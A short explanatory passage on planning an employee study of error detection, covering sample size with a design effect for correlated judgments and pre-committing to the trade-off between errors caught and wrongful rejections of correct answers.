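The number of employees comes from a standard calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 40% to 50%, the company needs about 400 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group. But 20 judgments by one person are not independent, because some people are more careful than others. To account for this, Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.20 between judgments by the same person when planning their study. On that assumption, the company needs 1 + 19 × 0.20 = 4.8 times as many judgments, or about 1,900 per group. At 20 judgments each, that is 95 people, and a group of 120 allows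 for some dropping out.

The company should also decide in advance how many wrongful rejections it would tolerate for each extra error caught. If it waits for the results, it can choose whichever measure favors the new feature. Suppose 5% of real answers are wrong. In every 1,000 answers, a ten-point rise in the detection rate then catches five more errors, while a one-point rise in the wrongful rejection rate means staff reject nine or ten more right answers. That may be a good trade if a wrongful rejection means an employee spends five minutes with the policy, while a missed error means a customer is told that their flooded kitchen is covered when it isn't.
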